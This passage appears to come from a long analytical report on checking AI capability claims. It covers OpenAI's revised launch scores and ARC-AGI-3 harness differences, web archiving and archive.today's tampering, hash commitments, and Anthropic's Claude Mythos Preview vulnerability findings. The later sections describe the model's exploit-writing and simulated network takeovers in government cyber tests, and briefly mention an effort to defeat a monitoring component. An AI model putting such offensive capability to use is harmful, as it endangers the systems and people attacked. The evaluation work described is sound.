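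Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford University, told Forlini that OpenAI's technical report on Astra gave "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is more than 70 pages long, and its table of contents shows about one page on hallucinations.

Reuel and Hardy also suspected that OpenAI had re-run tests under different conditions to get better scores, a practice the industry calls "benchmaxxing". They said a company can do this very quickly and that it helps with marketing. OpenAI discloses in a note under the post's tables that each score is the maximum at any effort setting, which allows for one form of benchmaxxing. This is the same kind of selection as Meta's choice among private variants on Arena. But if OpenAI had only wanted better numbers, it would have had no reason to raise Astra's reported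 hallucination rate back to 4.2%.

Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was less suspicious. He told Forlini that late changes did not surprise him, because the checkpoint, settings, harness and grading are typically still changing in the last days before a launch. But he wanted it to be an industry norm for companies to explain what changed when they revise a score. Chen's account explains differences between a draft and the published post well, but is less convincing for scores that changed after publication and then changed back.

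The most likely cause seems to be a mix-up between drafts. Separate research teams at OpenAI calculate the scores and send them to a central team for publication, and the company took down and republished the page mid-afternoon. If the republished page used a different draft of the tables, several scores would have changed at once and then returned to their old values as staff noticed. This is a guess, because OpenAI did not explain the changes on the page.

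### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 gives a model simple turn-based games without instructions. The model has to work out each game's rules and goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions the model needs with the number people needed, so a model that takes too many actions to finish a game does not get full marks.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which created the test, itself ran Astra in two harnesses, on games outside the public online set. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. It discards the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model carries forward only the notes it wrote down. In July the harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

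The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, uses two features of OpenAI's programming interface. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one action to the next, and it summarises a long history instead of cutting off the beginning, a technique known as compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost of every run:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness (nearest $100) | Cost, Provider Adapter (nearest $100) |
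|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The adapter runs scored higher and cost less at every setting. A model that retains its reasoning between turns does not have to work out the game again each time. On games that both harnesses solved at the same effort, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens in total.

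In the standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no private reasoning as with a little. Perhaps a model that cannot reason privately puts more of its reasoning into the notes, which are kept, while a model at low effort reasons privately and then loses that reasoning. If so, the standard harness partly measures how well a model performs after losing its reasoning.

The table also suggests why ARC-AGI-3 was the only score that rose between the press draft and the post. The draft's 98.6% matches the adapter run at "max" effort, and the published 99.9% matches the run at "high". OpenAI seems to have replaced the first score with the second because its rule is to report the best score at any effort. The six adapter runs average 98.3%, which better predicts what a new run would score. The difference hardly matters here, but reporting the best score could mislead readers on a noisier test.

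Sol's 7.8% came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%. Sol has no official score in the adapter, but in July OpenAI ran it on the public games and got 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% after turning on the same two features. Increasing 7.8% by the same factor gives about 22%, and by the same number of points about 33%.

OpenAI apparently made a similar estimate. On launch day intenex, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, quoted the post as putting Sol "in the ballpark of ~30%" with the adapter used for Astra. That sentence is not in the main text or footnotes of the 5 September version, but it may have been part of a chart. Astra's lead over Sol was therefore about 55 points in the standard harness and perhaps 70 in the adapter. The 92-point gap in OpenAI's table comes from comparing Astra's score in the adapter with Sol's in the standard harness.

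### Which score is the capability

The argument for using the 62.7% score is that every model is tested under the same conditions. ARC Prize argues that the model itself should decide what to remember, and that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. Special harnesses can also hide differences between models. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology site The Next Web, reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. If a different harness can improve a rival's result that much, a score of 99.9% is little help in judging which model is better.

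The case for the 99.9% score is that the standard harness does not preserve the model's earlier reasoning. OpenAI trains its models to build on that reasoning, and ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, both preserve it. The people whose play set the human baseline could also remember their earlier thinking. Any developer can turn on the two features, and OpenAI did not design them for this test.

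François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted this argument in July. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but allowed general-purpose settings available to all customers. He conceded that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

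TNW's headline is overstated. Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games with the same two features, so the features need a much stronger model to produce a near-perfect score. TNW also distinguishes between the assembled system that scored 99.9% and the model that OpenAI sells, but customers can turn on both features too. The 99.9% result is more relevant to someone building a product on OpenAI's interface, while 62.7% is better for ranking Astra against other companies' models.

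Both scores are accurate as long as each is reported with its harness. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result and explains the difference in the notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

Neither score proves or disproves the larger claim OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made when he welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". ARC Prize calls Astra's results a major milestone but does not claim that the model is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

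### How the mismatched comparison spread

The comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% began in OpenAI's table, which lists the two scores in the same row. In a footnote to the 99.9%, OpenAI disclosed that it ran Astra in its own harness with two changed settings, but not that Sol had run in a different harness. Readers could work that out only if they knew where the 7.8% came from, and writers who copied the row without its footnote left out the only hint that the setups differed.

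TNW (2026) did this in its launch coverage, reporting 99.9% on a test where Astra's predecessor "scored just 7.8%". A second TNW article, *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, presented the result as independent confirmation that Astra had reached human parity, quoting ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt as saying the model had beaten the human baseline on 96% of levels. An outside tester did obtain that result, which protects against the developer's bias, but the article did not tell readers that the test used the adapter.

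TNW then corrected itself in its article about harnesses, with unusual frankness for a news site. It wrote that the mismatched comparison "ran widely, and it ran here", explained what was wrong with both earlier articles, and gave 62.7% against 7.8% as the like-for-like figures. The same article also contains two small errors. It repeats Fortune's 99.99%, and it credits the word "benchmaxxing" to Reuel and Hardy, although in Fortune's article the word is Forlini's.

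In China, the summary on Huxiu's *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Astra，称其具备AGI级能力并开启新时代* (2026) reported a rise from 0.51% to 99.9% in half a year, "far above" a human average of 48%, and again did not mention the harness. The 48% matches an estimate OpenAI made in July from records of people playing. ARC Prize reports that people can solve all the games, and the lower figure reflects how many actions an average tester used.

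The Japanese edition of OpenAI's post kept the number but presented an outside test as OpenAI's own. In English, Kamradt called Astra the best model "we've ever tested" and said it had surpassed "our" human baseline, meaning ARC Prize's. The translation replaced "we" and "our" with "OpenAI".

TNW noticed that Chollet had given the standard-harness score as 66% in a post, while ARC Prize's published table has 62.7%. Beam AI, a software vendor, repeated "about 66%" on its blog as the ARC Prize team's result. No run in the table scored 66%, so Chollet may have been remembering a provisional result. The table is a better record than the post because it lists every run with its setting and cost. Beam AI's attribution is still understandable, since Chollet co-founded the organisation that ran the test.

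Writers could get this right by copying ARC Prize's launch-day post, which gave both results. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, reproduced it the same evening. Buntz (2026), writing for the trade publication Research & Development World, put both results in a headline, and the blogger Simon Willison gave both scores with their costs. All three used figures from ARC Prize, which ran the test, while TNW's launch report relied on the figures OpenAI had released.

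### What a correction notice should contain

OpenAI's launch post had no change log, but its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* has one, with entries for 9, 22 and 29 September. On 22 September, the company revised Astra's HealthBench scores to correct for a misconfiguration in the earlier tests. The entry includes the date and the cause but neither the old scores nor the new ones. Someone who had cited the old scores would have to find an earlier copy to learn how wrong they were.

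Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview opens with a changelog dated 8 April 2026, the day after the card came out. Anthropic corrected two model names and renamed its internal version of an index so that readers would not confuse it with the public one. It removed a quotation it had attributed to Mythos Preview, which actually came from Claude Opus 4.6. It also updated the findings of an outside group, Eleos AI Research, to match the latest version of the group's report. The entry on the quotation is the most useful because it identifies the section, the error and the true source. The entry on Eleos lists the sections but not the findings that changed.

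Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion report on the same model, has a similar log dated 10 April. In one entry, Anthropic clarifies that it had tried to defeat only one key component of its monitoring system. This narrows a safety claim that readers may already have relied on. If Anthropic had made the edit silently, those readers would have been left with the broader claim.

These logs are for technical reports, while the OpenAI launch post that was edited is a marketing page, so the difference is at least partly due to the type of document rather than the company. But journalists and customers get most of their numbers from launch posts, so a change log is at least as important there.

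Epoch AI's log for the first version of FrontierMath is closer to a good example for others to follow. In the entry for 23 January 2026, on the two faulty Tier 4 problems, Epoch AI explains the cause of each fault and names the models that got each problem right. It also describes what it re-marked or reran, and gives the corrected test a new version number, 1.1.4. The entry lacks only the scores from before and after the correction.

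A complete notice would give:

- the old and new values, with the date and time of the change;
- the cause, such as a typing error, a new run, different settings or a repaired test;
- the conditions of both measurements, if they differ;
- any comparison or statement elsewhere that the change affects;
- a link to the previous version.

For Sol's ExploitBench score, OpenAI could have written:

> 5 September 2026: We have changed GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ExploitBench (June–August 2026) from 11.5% back to 5.5%, the value we first published on 3 September. The 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers cannot use. The 5.5% may understate the model's ability, because the benchmark stops each attempt after 300 turns. Astra's score is still 39.0%, so its lead over Sol is 33.5 points instead of 27.5. We link to the previous version of this post below.

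OpenAI published part of this in a footnote, where it attributes the 5.5% to the 300-turn limit and mentions that Sol scored 11.5% "when hitting fewer limits". The footnote omits that the post had shown 11.5% for more than a day. It also omits the reason OpenAI gave Forlini for considering the reversal, which was that the higher score reflected a reasoning level that customers could not buy.

Without such notices, anyone citing a launch post should record when they read it and, where possible, take the score from whoever ran the test, which is ARC Prize for ARC-AGI-3 and usually Epoch AI for FrontierMath. The hallucination test and the recent-vulnerabilities version of ExploitBench are OpenAI's own, so outsiders can trace those scores only through OpenAI's documents and any archived copies of the post.

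## Archived copies: what they prove and how they fail

Forlini could trace OpenAI's edits to the Astra launch post because an internet archive had saved earlier copies. But archives miss many pages, and in 2026 Wikipedia's editors found that one popular archive had altered some of its copies.

### How an archive saves a page

The Internet Archive, a US nonprofit, runs the best-known web archive, the Wayback Machine, which has been saving pages since 1996. *Salon's closure and its 250,000 articles in the Wayback Machine* (2026) explains that web archives rely mostly on crawlers, programs that visit pages automatically. Readers can also use the Wayback Machine's Save Page Now feature to request a copy of a particular page.

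A crawler downloads the page's main file and then the images, style sheets and scripts that the file refers to. The archive stores these files with the time it fetched them. When someone opens the copy, their browser reassembles the page from the stored files.

The address of each Wayback Machine copy contains a 14-digit timestamp giving the year, month, day, hour, minute and second, according to Wikipedia's *Help:Archiving a source*. The time is in Universal Time, so a copy made at 2:23 p.m. Eastern on 3 September 2026 has a timestamp beginning 202609031823, and one made after 8 p.m. that evening has the next day's date.

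The timestamp records when the archive fetched the page, which may be long after the publisher wrote or changed it. Two different copies therefore show only that the page was edited at some point between them. Any score that OpenAI posted and removed in the two hours between the fifth and sixth copies of the Astra post would appear in neither copy. Images and data files have their own capture times, so a chart in an archived page may date from a different day than the text around it.

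Many leaderboards are hard to archive because a script loads the table after the page opens. A crawler that does not run the script saves the page without the table. Even a copy that includes the table may show only the default view, which is a problem for a leaderboard like Arena's, where turning style control on or off can change which model ranks first. Crawlers also have no accounts, so on a page that requires a login they usually save only the login form.

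Some archives open each page in a real browser and store a fixed picture of it. This method handles scripts better but loses other content. Archive.today worked this way and could not save PDFs, according to Archive Team, a volunteer group that preserves websites. It therefore could not save most system cards, which companies usually publish as PDFs.

Lerner, Kohno and Roesner showed in *Rewriting History* that outsiders can sometimes change what a reader sees in an old copy without breaking into the archive. If a page depends on a script that the archive never stored, whoever now controls the script's address can put a new script there and have the archive save it. The new script may then run inside the old page. A site can also recognise an archive's crawler and send it different content from what people see. Both tricks take effort and seem unlikely for a benchmark score, but they are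 reasons to keep a screenshot as well.

### How quickly pages vanish or change

*When Online Content Disappears* (Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2024) sampled pages for each year from 2013 to 2023 from Common Crawl, a public collection of crawled pages, and checked whether they still opened. Of the pages from 2013, 38% were no longer accessible a decade later. Across all years, the loss was 25%, according to ISSN's summary of the study.

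If pages vanished at a constant rate, a 38% loss over ten years would mean losing 4.7% of the remaining pages each year (0.953¹⁰ ≈ 0.62). With equal samples from every year, the overall loss would be about 20%. The actual loss was 25%, which suggests that pages are most at risk when they are new, or that recent pages are less durable than older ones.

Pew also found at least one broken link on 21% of government pages and 23% of news pages, and at least one dead reference link on 54% of Wikipedia pages. A page with many links has many chances to contain a dead one, so these figures make link failure sound more common than it is. If an article had 20 reference links and they failed independently, a failure rate of 3.8% per link would give it a 54% chance of having at least one dead link.

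Readers are more likely to notice a dead link than a page that still opens but no longer contains the cited information. Jonathan Zittrain, Kendra Albert and Lawrence Lessig called both problems "reference rot". In *Perma* (2014), they reported it in more than 70% of the links in the law journals they studied and 50% of those in US Supreme Court opinions. Albert's 2013 blog post, also titled *Perma* and based on a draft, gave a range of 60% to 70% for journals, so citations of this study need to specify the version.

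The Supreme Court had used 555 links since 1996, according to TIME. One link, in a 2011 opinion by Justice Samuel Alito, led to an address that a stranger later took over. The new page began, "Aren't you glad you didn't cite to this Web page?" Software that checks only for dead links would have missed the change because the address still loaded a page.

These rates are at best a rough guide to AI companies' pages, because Common Crawl contains pages of every kind and a large company is unlikely to lose a system card by accident. For a launch post, an unannounced edit in the first few days is probably a bigger risk than disappearance.

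Readers cannot assume that someone else saved a copy. The Internet Archive's *FAQ Publishers Blocking the Wayback Machine* cites an analysis by Sawood Alam, a data scientist there, which found that the Wayback Machine held roughly 15% of the vanished pages in Pew's study. If a quarter of all pages vanished, about 21% of the sample had neither a live page nor a Wayback Machine copy. Well-known sites are archived much more thoroughly. When the online magazine Salon announced its closure on 5 November 2026, the Wayback Machine already had more than 250,000 of its articles, because it had been saving them for nearly three decades.

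### Publishers that block the Internet Archive

Many publishers now stop the Internet Archive from saving their pages because they fear that AI companies will use the copies as training data. Reddit announced a block in 2025, saying it had caught AI companies taking its data from the Wayback Machine. The Archive could then save only Reddit's homepage, according to a report quoted by Willison. The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine* reports that The New York Times began a "hard block" late that year. Engadget's *Publishers are blocking the Internet Archive* quotes a Times spokesperson who objected that the Wayback Machine gave "unfettered access to Times content".

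Counts of news sites that block the Internet Archive depend on which sites people checked. Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* reported 241 news sites in February 2026. WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) counted 23 major news sites that blocked one crawler. *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* (Deck and Tameez, May 2026) counted only local sites in the United States. Karl Bode, in Techdirt's *wayback machine* section, wrote that the number of outlets had "soared" to about 340 organisations. But the 340 are websites, and five companies own many of them, so a few corporate decisions may account for much of the total.

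Some publishers restrict access to archived copies without blocking the Internet Archive's crawler. The Guardian, for example, hides its articles from people who search the Wayback Machine. Failing to find a copy therefore does not show that a page never existed, or even that the Archive never saved it.

The Internet Archive calls publishers' fears that AI companies take their work through its archive "unfounded" and credits the journalist Andrew Deck with explaining why. Deck's quoted statement is more cautious. He said that many publishers had acted as a precaution and that none could point to direct evidence that an AI company had done this. Reddit says it has such evidence, and The Next Web cites a 2023 Washington Post analysis that found data from the Internet Archive in major AI training sets. The fear is reasonable, even though no news publisher has shown that it suffered this harm.

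Blocking may still be a poor remedy. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that it will erase historical records without stopping AI. AI companies can look for the same text elsewhere, but a reader checking what a newspaper printed last year may have no other copy. Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, says the service limits how fast anyone can download pages and monitors for scraping. The Archive says more than 100 news articles a month rely on its copies.

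The blocks mainly affect secondary sources on AI capabilities, since the companies publish their own reports on other sites. But many readers learn about scores from the news. If a newspaper that blocks archives corrects a score without saying so, it may be impossible to show what it first printed.

### The altered copies at archive.today

Wikipedia's editors often used archive.today, which has no connection with the Internet Archive, for pages that the Wayback Machine lacked. Legoktm (2026) writes in *Proposal for a dedicated archive site for Wikipedia* that it was especially good at saving difficult websites. By early 2026, English Wikipedia had almost 700,000 links to archive.today.

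*English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* (Mitchsavl, 2026) covers the dispute in The Signpost, a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors. In January, archive.today changed the page where it checks that visitors are human, adding a script that made their browsers send repeated requests to a small blog to overload it. The blogger, Jani Patokallio, had investigated who ran the archive. On 7 February, English Wikipedia's editors opened a formal discussion of what to do. The main argument against dropping the service was that many sources survived nowhere else.

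Editors found evidence on 18 February that the operator had also changed some archived pages, replacing a name with Patokallio's. Mitchsavl calls the original name an alias of the operator, while heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of links* calls it another person's name. Both may be right, because the operator seems to have borrowed the name from a real person. The discussion closed on 20 February, after more than 200 editors took part. They decided to stop using archive.today, remove existing links and eventually block new ones.

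An editor, VampaVampa, objected to the decision, arguing that only one case of tampering was known, in unusual circumstances, and that the discussion had closed just over seven hours after it was reported. By Mitchsavl's dates, more than a day had passed. Another editor, GreenLipstickLesbian, replied that anyone could check the altered pages because the discussion linked to archived copies of them. Those copies became more important when archive.today reversed its changes, as *Wikipedia officially blacklists all links to Archive Today over bizarre DDoS attack* reports.

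The evidence shows that archive.today's operator altered a few pages in a personal feud, but not that other copies are false. An old benchmark table on the site is probably accurate. But a reader with no other copy cannot rule out tampering, and the operator has been willing to do it. VampaVampa was right that little tampering had come to light, but the editors still had good reason to stop relying on the archive.

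French Wikipedia soon blocked the site too. An administrator at first refused to block it across all Wikimedia projects because one community's decision was not enough. Legoktm writes that a wider ban followed a few months later. Editors are replacing the links with copies from the Internet Archive or the smaller service Ghostarchive when these are available. If the original page is still online, they can remove the archive link.

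The Internet Archive cooperates with publishers, so its collection has gaps. Archive.today saved pages that publishers did not want copied, but its operator was anonymous and accountable to no one.

### How to save a source

Wikipedia encourages its editors to archive a page at the same time as they cite it, according to Wikipedia's help page on using the Wayback Machine, *Help:Using the Wayback Machine*. Someone citing a capability claim can do the same in a few minutes:

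1. On the day of reading, save the page in two archives that make their own copies, such as the Wayback Machine and Ghostarchive. Sending the Wayback Machine's copy to a second archive only duplicates the first one's errors.
2. Open both copies and check that the score is visible. If a script or menu hides it, take a screenshot.
3. Download the page or PDF and compute its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Put the hash somewhere that other people can see and date, because anyone who can change both the file and a private note of its hash can make them match.
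4. Write down the version number of a paper or system card, or the date of its latest change if it has no number.
5. Cite the live address and the archived address, with the time of the copy. The live page may contain a later correction, while the archived copy contains what the writer relied on.

The hash should come from the downloaded file, because an archive may assemble the same stored page slightly differently on each visit, which changes the hash even without tampering.

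A note on Astra's hallucination rate could read:

OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra*, dated 3 September 2026, gives Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2%. The citation for this figure records when the post was read (2:25 p.m. Eastern), its live address, the addresses of two archived copies, the timestamp of the first copy, and a hash of the saved file.

With this note, a reader who opened the post that evening and saw 2% would have known that OpenAI had changed the figure.

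The second archive matters even when the first archive's operator is honest. The Internet Archive has removed pages at the request of people who disliked their contents, according to *Wikipedia:Archive your sources*. That page recommended archive.today as the backup, so the choice of a second archive needs occasional review. Perma.cc, which Zittrain, Albert and Lessig proposed as a remedy for reference rot, spreads preservation among libraries so that it does not depend on a single operator.

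### Signatures and trusted timestamps

An archive can protect a copy with a digital signature. It combines the copy's hash with a secret key to produce a code that anyone can check with the matching public key. If an outsider changes the file, the check fails. But a signature would not have stopped archive.today's operator from altering pages, because the operator would have held the secret key and could have signed the altered versions too.

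A trusted timestamp covers that case. The archive, or a reader, sends only the copy's hash to a timestamp authority, an independent service that returns a signed statement containing the hash and the current time. To check the copy later, a reader recomputes its hash, compares it with the one in the statement and verifies the authority's signature. If the hashes match and the signature is valid, this proves that the file existed in exactly that form by the stated time. If archive.today had obtained such a timestamp for every page when it saved it, an old page altered by the operator in 2026 would not have matched its original timestamp.

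Neither a signature nor a timestamp proves that the website displayed the content. Someone could download OpenAI's post, change 4.2% to 2%, and sign and timestamp the forgery. Legoktm suggests using the encrypted connection between the browser and the website as evidence, but an ordinary record of that connection is not enough. The browser and the website share the keys that protect the content, so the person running the browser could have invented the website's replies. More elaborate systems involve a third party in the connection so that the user cannot forge a reply alone. For most citations, matching copies in two independent archives are simpler and nearly as convincing, since a forger would have to deceive both.

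### Copyright and privacy

Publishers object that archives copy whole articles without permission and let people read them without paying. Some of archive.today's defenders conceded this by arguing that Wikipedia needed the service to get around paywalls. But checking a citation rarely requires making the whole article public. Legoktm proposes an archive that would show readers only the passages an article cites, which would strengthen a claim of fair use under US law. Editors who needed the full text would get it in exchange for contributions to Wikipedia, perhaps five edits per page. Legoktm acknowledges that the proposal could shift legal risk from the archive to the people who upload pages.

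Copyright protects an article's wording but not facts such as a score, so a writer reporting a capability claim can publish the score with a short quotation and keep the full archived copy private. The rules on private copies differ between countries.

Privacy is a stronger objection when the source is a person's post. Pew found that nearly 20% of tweets disappeared within months, often because people had changed or deleted their accounts. Some of them will have had good reasons, and a permanent copy overrides their choice. The case for keeping a copy is much stronger when a company or one of its executives makes a public claim about a product, because customers and investors may act on the claim. When the source is a private person's forum comment, saving that comment without the rest of the discussion is usually enough.

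A page saved from a logged-in browser can contain the user's name, private messages or the codes that keep the user logged in. The copy should be checked for these before anyone uploads it to a public archive.

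## Claude Mythos Preview: claims backed by evidence to be shown later

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could use to crash a system or take it over. It withheld most of the evidence because over 99% of the flaws had no fix yet, and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Outsiders could not repeat the search either, because Anthropic gave the model only to selected companies and open-source developers through Project Glasswing.

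Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic set out the claim in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* on launch day, 7 April. They gave full details of a few bugs that already had fixes, including a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and a 17-year-old one in FreeBSD. They also published 15 hash commitments so readers could check later that certain reports and demonstration programs had existed in April.

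### From 198 reports to thousands of vulnerabilities

Anthropic ran many copies of the model on each program and started each copy on a different file. Each copy read the code, ran the program to test for possible flaws and reported any it found. Another copy then judged whether the bug was real and worth pursuing. Claude also rated each bug's severity, from low to critical.

Human contractors had reviewed 198 of these reports by launch day. They gave the same severity rating as Claude in 89% of cases and came within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues estimated that, if those rates held, the remaining findings would include over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more high-severity ones, though they acknowledged that they could not be certain of this.

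Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that the claim of "thousands" rested on only 198 reviews. A random sample of that size would have been adequate, since the standard error of an 89% agreement rate on 198 reports is only 2.2 points. The larger problem is that this sample was probably not random, because Anthropic sent its most severe findings to the contractors first. An overall agreement rate can also hide poor agreement on the rating that matters most.

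Later figures show that it did. By 2 November 2026, outside security firms had rated 1,868 findings that Claude had also rated. They agreed exactly in 88.0% of cases, very close to the April figure, but much less often when Claude had rated a bug critical:

| Claude's rating | Findings | Firms gave the same rating |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 302 | 170 (56%) |
| High | 1,128 | 1,079 (96%) |
| Medium | 404 | 367 (91%) |
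| Low | 34 | 27 (79%) |

The firms downgraded most of the disputed critical bugs by one level, to high. Of the 1,430 bugs that Claude rated high or critical, the firms also rated 96% high or critical. But they rated only 189 bugs critical in total, while Claude rated 302 critical. If the April estimate of over a thousand critical bugs was a count of Claude's ratings, and Claude overcounted by the same proportion, the estimate was about 60% too high.

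### The critics' case

In *Claude Mythos & Project Glasswing*, the security writer Ottenheimer (2026) advised companies in June not to pay extra for Mythos Preview or rely on it. By late May, Anthropic had counted 23,019 findings, but people had checked only 1,752 of them, and Anthropic could show 75 fixes. Ottenheimer rightly pointed out that the 90.6% accuracy rate Anthropic reported applied only to the checked findings. The low number of fixes is weaker evidence against the model, because after seven weeks it depends heavily on how fast reviewers and volunteer maintainers work.

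Ottenheimer also disputed that the FreeBSD bug was a discovery. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology had fixed the same shared code in 2007, but FreeBSD imported an unfixed copy the next year. The old fix was public, so the model could have learned it in training. Carlini and colleagues had argued that a previously unknown bug must be a genuine discovery because it cannot have appeared in the training data. The FreeBSD case shows that this does not always hold, since a bug can be unknown in one program and documented in another. Finding the bug was still useful, as FreeBSD's users had been exposed for 17 years, but it is poor evidence that the model can find new kinds of flaw.

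Ottenheimer's third argument was that cheaper models could do the same work. The security company AISLE reported that all eight open models it tested detected the FreeBSD bug, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens. Testers who repeat a published discovery know where to look, which makes the task easier. Stronger evidence comes from Niels Provos, who wrote the faulty OpenBSD code in 1998. He used other models to reproduce the discovery of that bug and to find new vulnerabilities. His results make Mythos Preview look less exceptional at finding bugs, but they also make it more believable that Anthropic found many of them.

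Anthropic's claim of a large lead was mainly about exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a vulnerability. In one test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that limits the damage an exploit can do, so the result does not show that Mythos Preview found 181 ways to take over a user's computer. On Linux, Carlini and colleagues reported that the model failed to exploit the flaws it found from outside the machine, but had nearly a dozen successes as a user who already had an account on it. Tom's Hardware therefore understated the evidence when it wrote that the model had been unable to exploit any of its Linux findings.

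### The UK government's test

One outside tester, the AI Security Institute, did get access to the model. The institute reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model solved 73% of expert-level tasks in which it had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete tasks at that level before April 2025.

The institute, a UK government body, also built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on "Cooling Tower", a simulation of industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack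 industrial systems.

These simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The results support Anthropic's claim that the model is unusually skilled, but the institute did not count or check the vulnerabilities Anthropic was withholding.

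In May the institute tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could easily be luck, since two equally good checkpoints would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time. The success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's partners also received the newer checkpoint, so "Mythos Preview" referred to at least two versions within a few weeks.

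### How a hash commitment works

A hash function turns a text of any length into a code of fixed length. To make a commitment, someone publishes the code and keeps the text private. Later they publish the text, and anyone can compute its code and check whether it matches the one published earlier.

As a simplified example, suppose a developer wants to commit to a test score of 72 without revealing it yet. The developer uses a hash function that squares a number, divides the result by 997 and keeps the remainder.

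1. The square of 72 is 5,184, which leaves a remainder of 199 when divided by 997. The developer publishes 199.
2. A month later, the developer reveals the score of 72.
3. Readers repeat the calculation, get 199 and know that the score matches the commitment.

This version does not keep the score secret, because a rival can run every number from 0 to 99 through the function and find that only 72 gives 199. Any real hash function has the same weakness when the text is easy to guess.

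The developer can fix this by adding random data, often called a salt. Suppose the developer draws the random number 5083 and writes it after the score, making 725083, which gives a remainder of 903. A rival who tries every score learns nothing, because about 20 of the 10,000 possible random numbers give 903 for each score. Later, the developer reveals both the score and the random number.

But the short code now lets the developer cheat. The number 950405 also gives 903, so the developer could later claim to have committed to a score of 95 with the random number 0405. Real hash functions prevent this by using far longer codes. SHA3-224, which Anthropic used in April, has about 2.7 × 10⁶⁷ possible codes. Finding any two texts with the same code would take around 5 × 10³³ attempts, far more than any computer could make.

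Anthropic's April documents would have been safe without a salt, because a long report or program contains too much detail for anyone to guess exactly. A short record giving only a program's name and the type of bug would need a salt, because an attacker could otherwise try likely combinations and learn which programs had unfixed flaws.

A successful check proves that the text existed in exactly that form when the hash was published, but not that it is true. Carlini and colleagues admitted in a footnote that the files behind their hashes "could be empty". Readers can rule that out, because the SHA3-224 hash of an empty file begins with 6b4e0342 and none of the 15 hashes does. The files could still contain unrelated text, or describe bugs that do not exist or do no harm. Anthropic also chose which 15 documents to mention, so they would not show that the other findings were equally good.

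A commitment can still make a claim more credible before anyone sees the evidence. Anthropic promised to publish the documents by a deadline, so if it had made up the bugs, people would find out by then.

### The 15 hashes from April

Anthropic promised to replace each hash with a link to its document no later than 135 days after reporting the vulnerability to the software's maker. A copy of the post from 17 July, 101 days after publication, still showed all 15 hashes. Anthropic had probably not missed its deadline, because only bugs reported before 4 March would have been overdue by then, and the post described what the team had found "over the past month".

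For any bug reported by launch day, the deadline was 20 August at the latest, so the July copy is too early to show whether Anthropic met it. Anthropic may not have reported all of the bugs by 7 April, and the list of hashes gives no reporting dates, so readers cannot work out the deadline for each document. Publishing those dates would have made the promise much easier to check. One of the 15 hashes covered a flaw that had become public on the morning of the launch, and even that document was still unpublished in July.

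Readers cannot check a hash against other publications about the same bug. The April list includes a report on a FreeBSD flaw that lets an ordinary user gain full control of a machine. Anthropic has since named a FreeBSD flaw of that kind in its public records. The two may well be the same bug, but only the exact document from April can reproduce the April hash.

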